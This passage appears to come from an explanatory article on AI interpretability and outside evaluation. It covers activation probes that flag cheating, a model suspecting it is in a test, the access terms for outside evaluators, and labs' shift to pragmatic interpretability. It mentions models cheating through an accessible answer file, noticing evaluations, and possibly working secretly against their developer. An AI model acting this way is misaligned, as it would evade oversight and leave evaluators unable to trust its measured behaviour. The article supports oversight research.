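Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of its probes would be valuable. The title also claims more than the signal supports. A signal that accompanies cheating is enough for a monitor, but it could reflect a recognisable situation, such as an answer file that the model can open, rather than knowledge that the action is wrong. If so, the probe might also flag a model that noticed the file and left it alone.

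A fair comparison between the two kinds of monitor would use the same transcripts and set both to the same false-alarm rate, such as 1% of honest transcripts. Researchers would then need to count the violations each monitor caught and the violations only one of them caught. A probe that finds 60% of violations may still be useful alongside a text monitor that finds 80%, if the probe catches most of the violations the text monitor misses. Lindsey lists improving, evaluating and deploying activation monitors among the tasks that the decline in monitorability has made more urgent.

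OpenAI relies mainly on behaviour to measure alignment. Its account of its methods describes fixed tests, observations of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct, none of which involve reading activations. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A written suspicion is therefore some evidence that a model is being tested, but models also sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one.

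### Who is allowed to look

The developer of a closed model has access to its activations and full written reasoning, while users may see only a summary of the reasoning. Outside evaluators get whatever access the developer grants, which varies by arrangement.

METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how narrow the terms of an outside review can be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a report can check whether its argument follows from the evidence presented, but not whether that evidence is complete. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expect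 different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

METR was also one of three outside groups that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz infers from details in the system card that METR doesn't get to run many tests. The evidence METR cites includes results that Anthropic reported to it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the needs of each assessment, they can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's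 chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

| Outside group | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's August risk report | The internal version of the report | No other evidence; Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| UK AI Security Institute, testing OpenAI's models | Full written reasoning | For a time, OpenAI asked it to process this reasoning only with OpenAI's own models |
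| Apollo Research, working inside OpenAI for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information |

The AI Security Institute complained that the restriction on it made the evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The restriction also ruled out having another company's model read the reasoning, the obvious response to the risk of shared blind spots.

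Apollo's six-person team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These protections are reasonable, but readers may still get a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

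Goodfire has the assignment most directly concerned with reading activations. Its interpretability researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, chiefly to monitor and debug training runs. This gives an outside company access to the evidence that the Hugging Face investigation lacked. The assessors have only just begun, so it is too early to know how much of their findings will become public.

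### What the laboratories now aim for

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team, which includes Neel Nanda, now chooses problems it considers important for making advanced AI go well and is particularly well placed to solve, and it measures progress by empirical results. Henry quotes the team's judgement that most existing techniques work poorly on important behaviours of current systems, which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments. The Hugging Face agents closely fit that description.

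Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

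His reasons have more to do with need than with failure. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and real incidents require explanations now, so a method that gives partial answers this year may be more useful than a complete one later. But a team that expected to understand models fully within 18 months would have had little reason to change its priorities. The change therefore suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect complete reverse-engineering soon enough to rely on it for current safety work.

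They are easier to reconcile with the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set in 2025. An auditor can detect a problem without understanding the whole model, just as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. But nobody can calculate whether the tools have found most of a frontier model's problems, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can plant a known number of faults in a model, but these may be easier to find than natural ones. They could also take problems that came to light by other means, such as the break-ins, and count how many the internal tools had already flagged.

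### The case for understanding everything

Some researchers still pursue a full account of how models work. A monitor built for known kinds of misconduct may miss a new kind, and finding no dangerous plan is reassuring only if the tools would probably have found one that existed. Hyperdimensional says that if interpretability were a solved science, developers could weaken the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, explain exactly why it did something strange, and watch its internals for deception while people used it. The essay stresses that the field is very far from this.

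Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, once suggested that a large part of a neural network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Nick Cammarata left the field pessimistic about its progress, but he now argues in his essay that neurons are largely readable. If his new view is right, the pragmatic turn may have come just as the ambitious programme was becoming practical.

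In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but his detailed audit figures come from a model with 32 billion. Hindustan Times considers it too early to tell whether the approach will work for the millions of neurons in frontier models. Several OpenAI employees outside interpretability called Cammarata's essay historic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were more restrained. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance in understanding how these models form, but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved.
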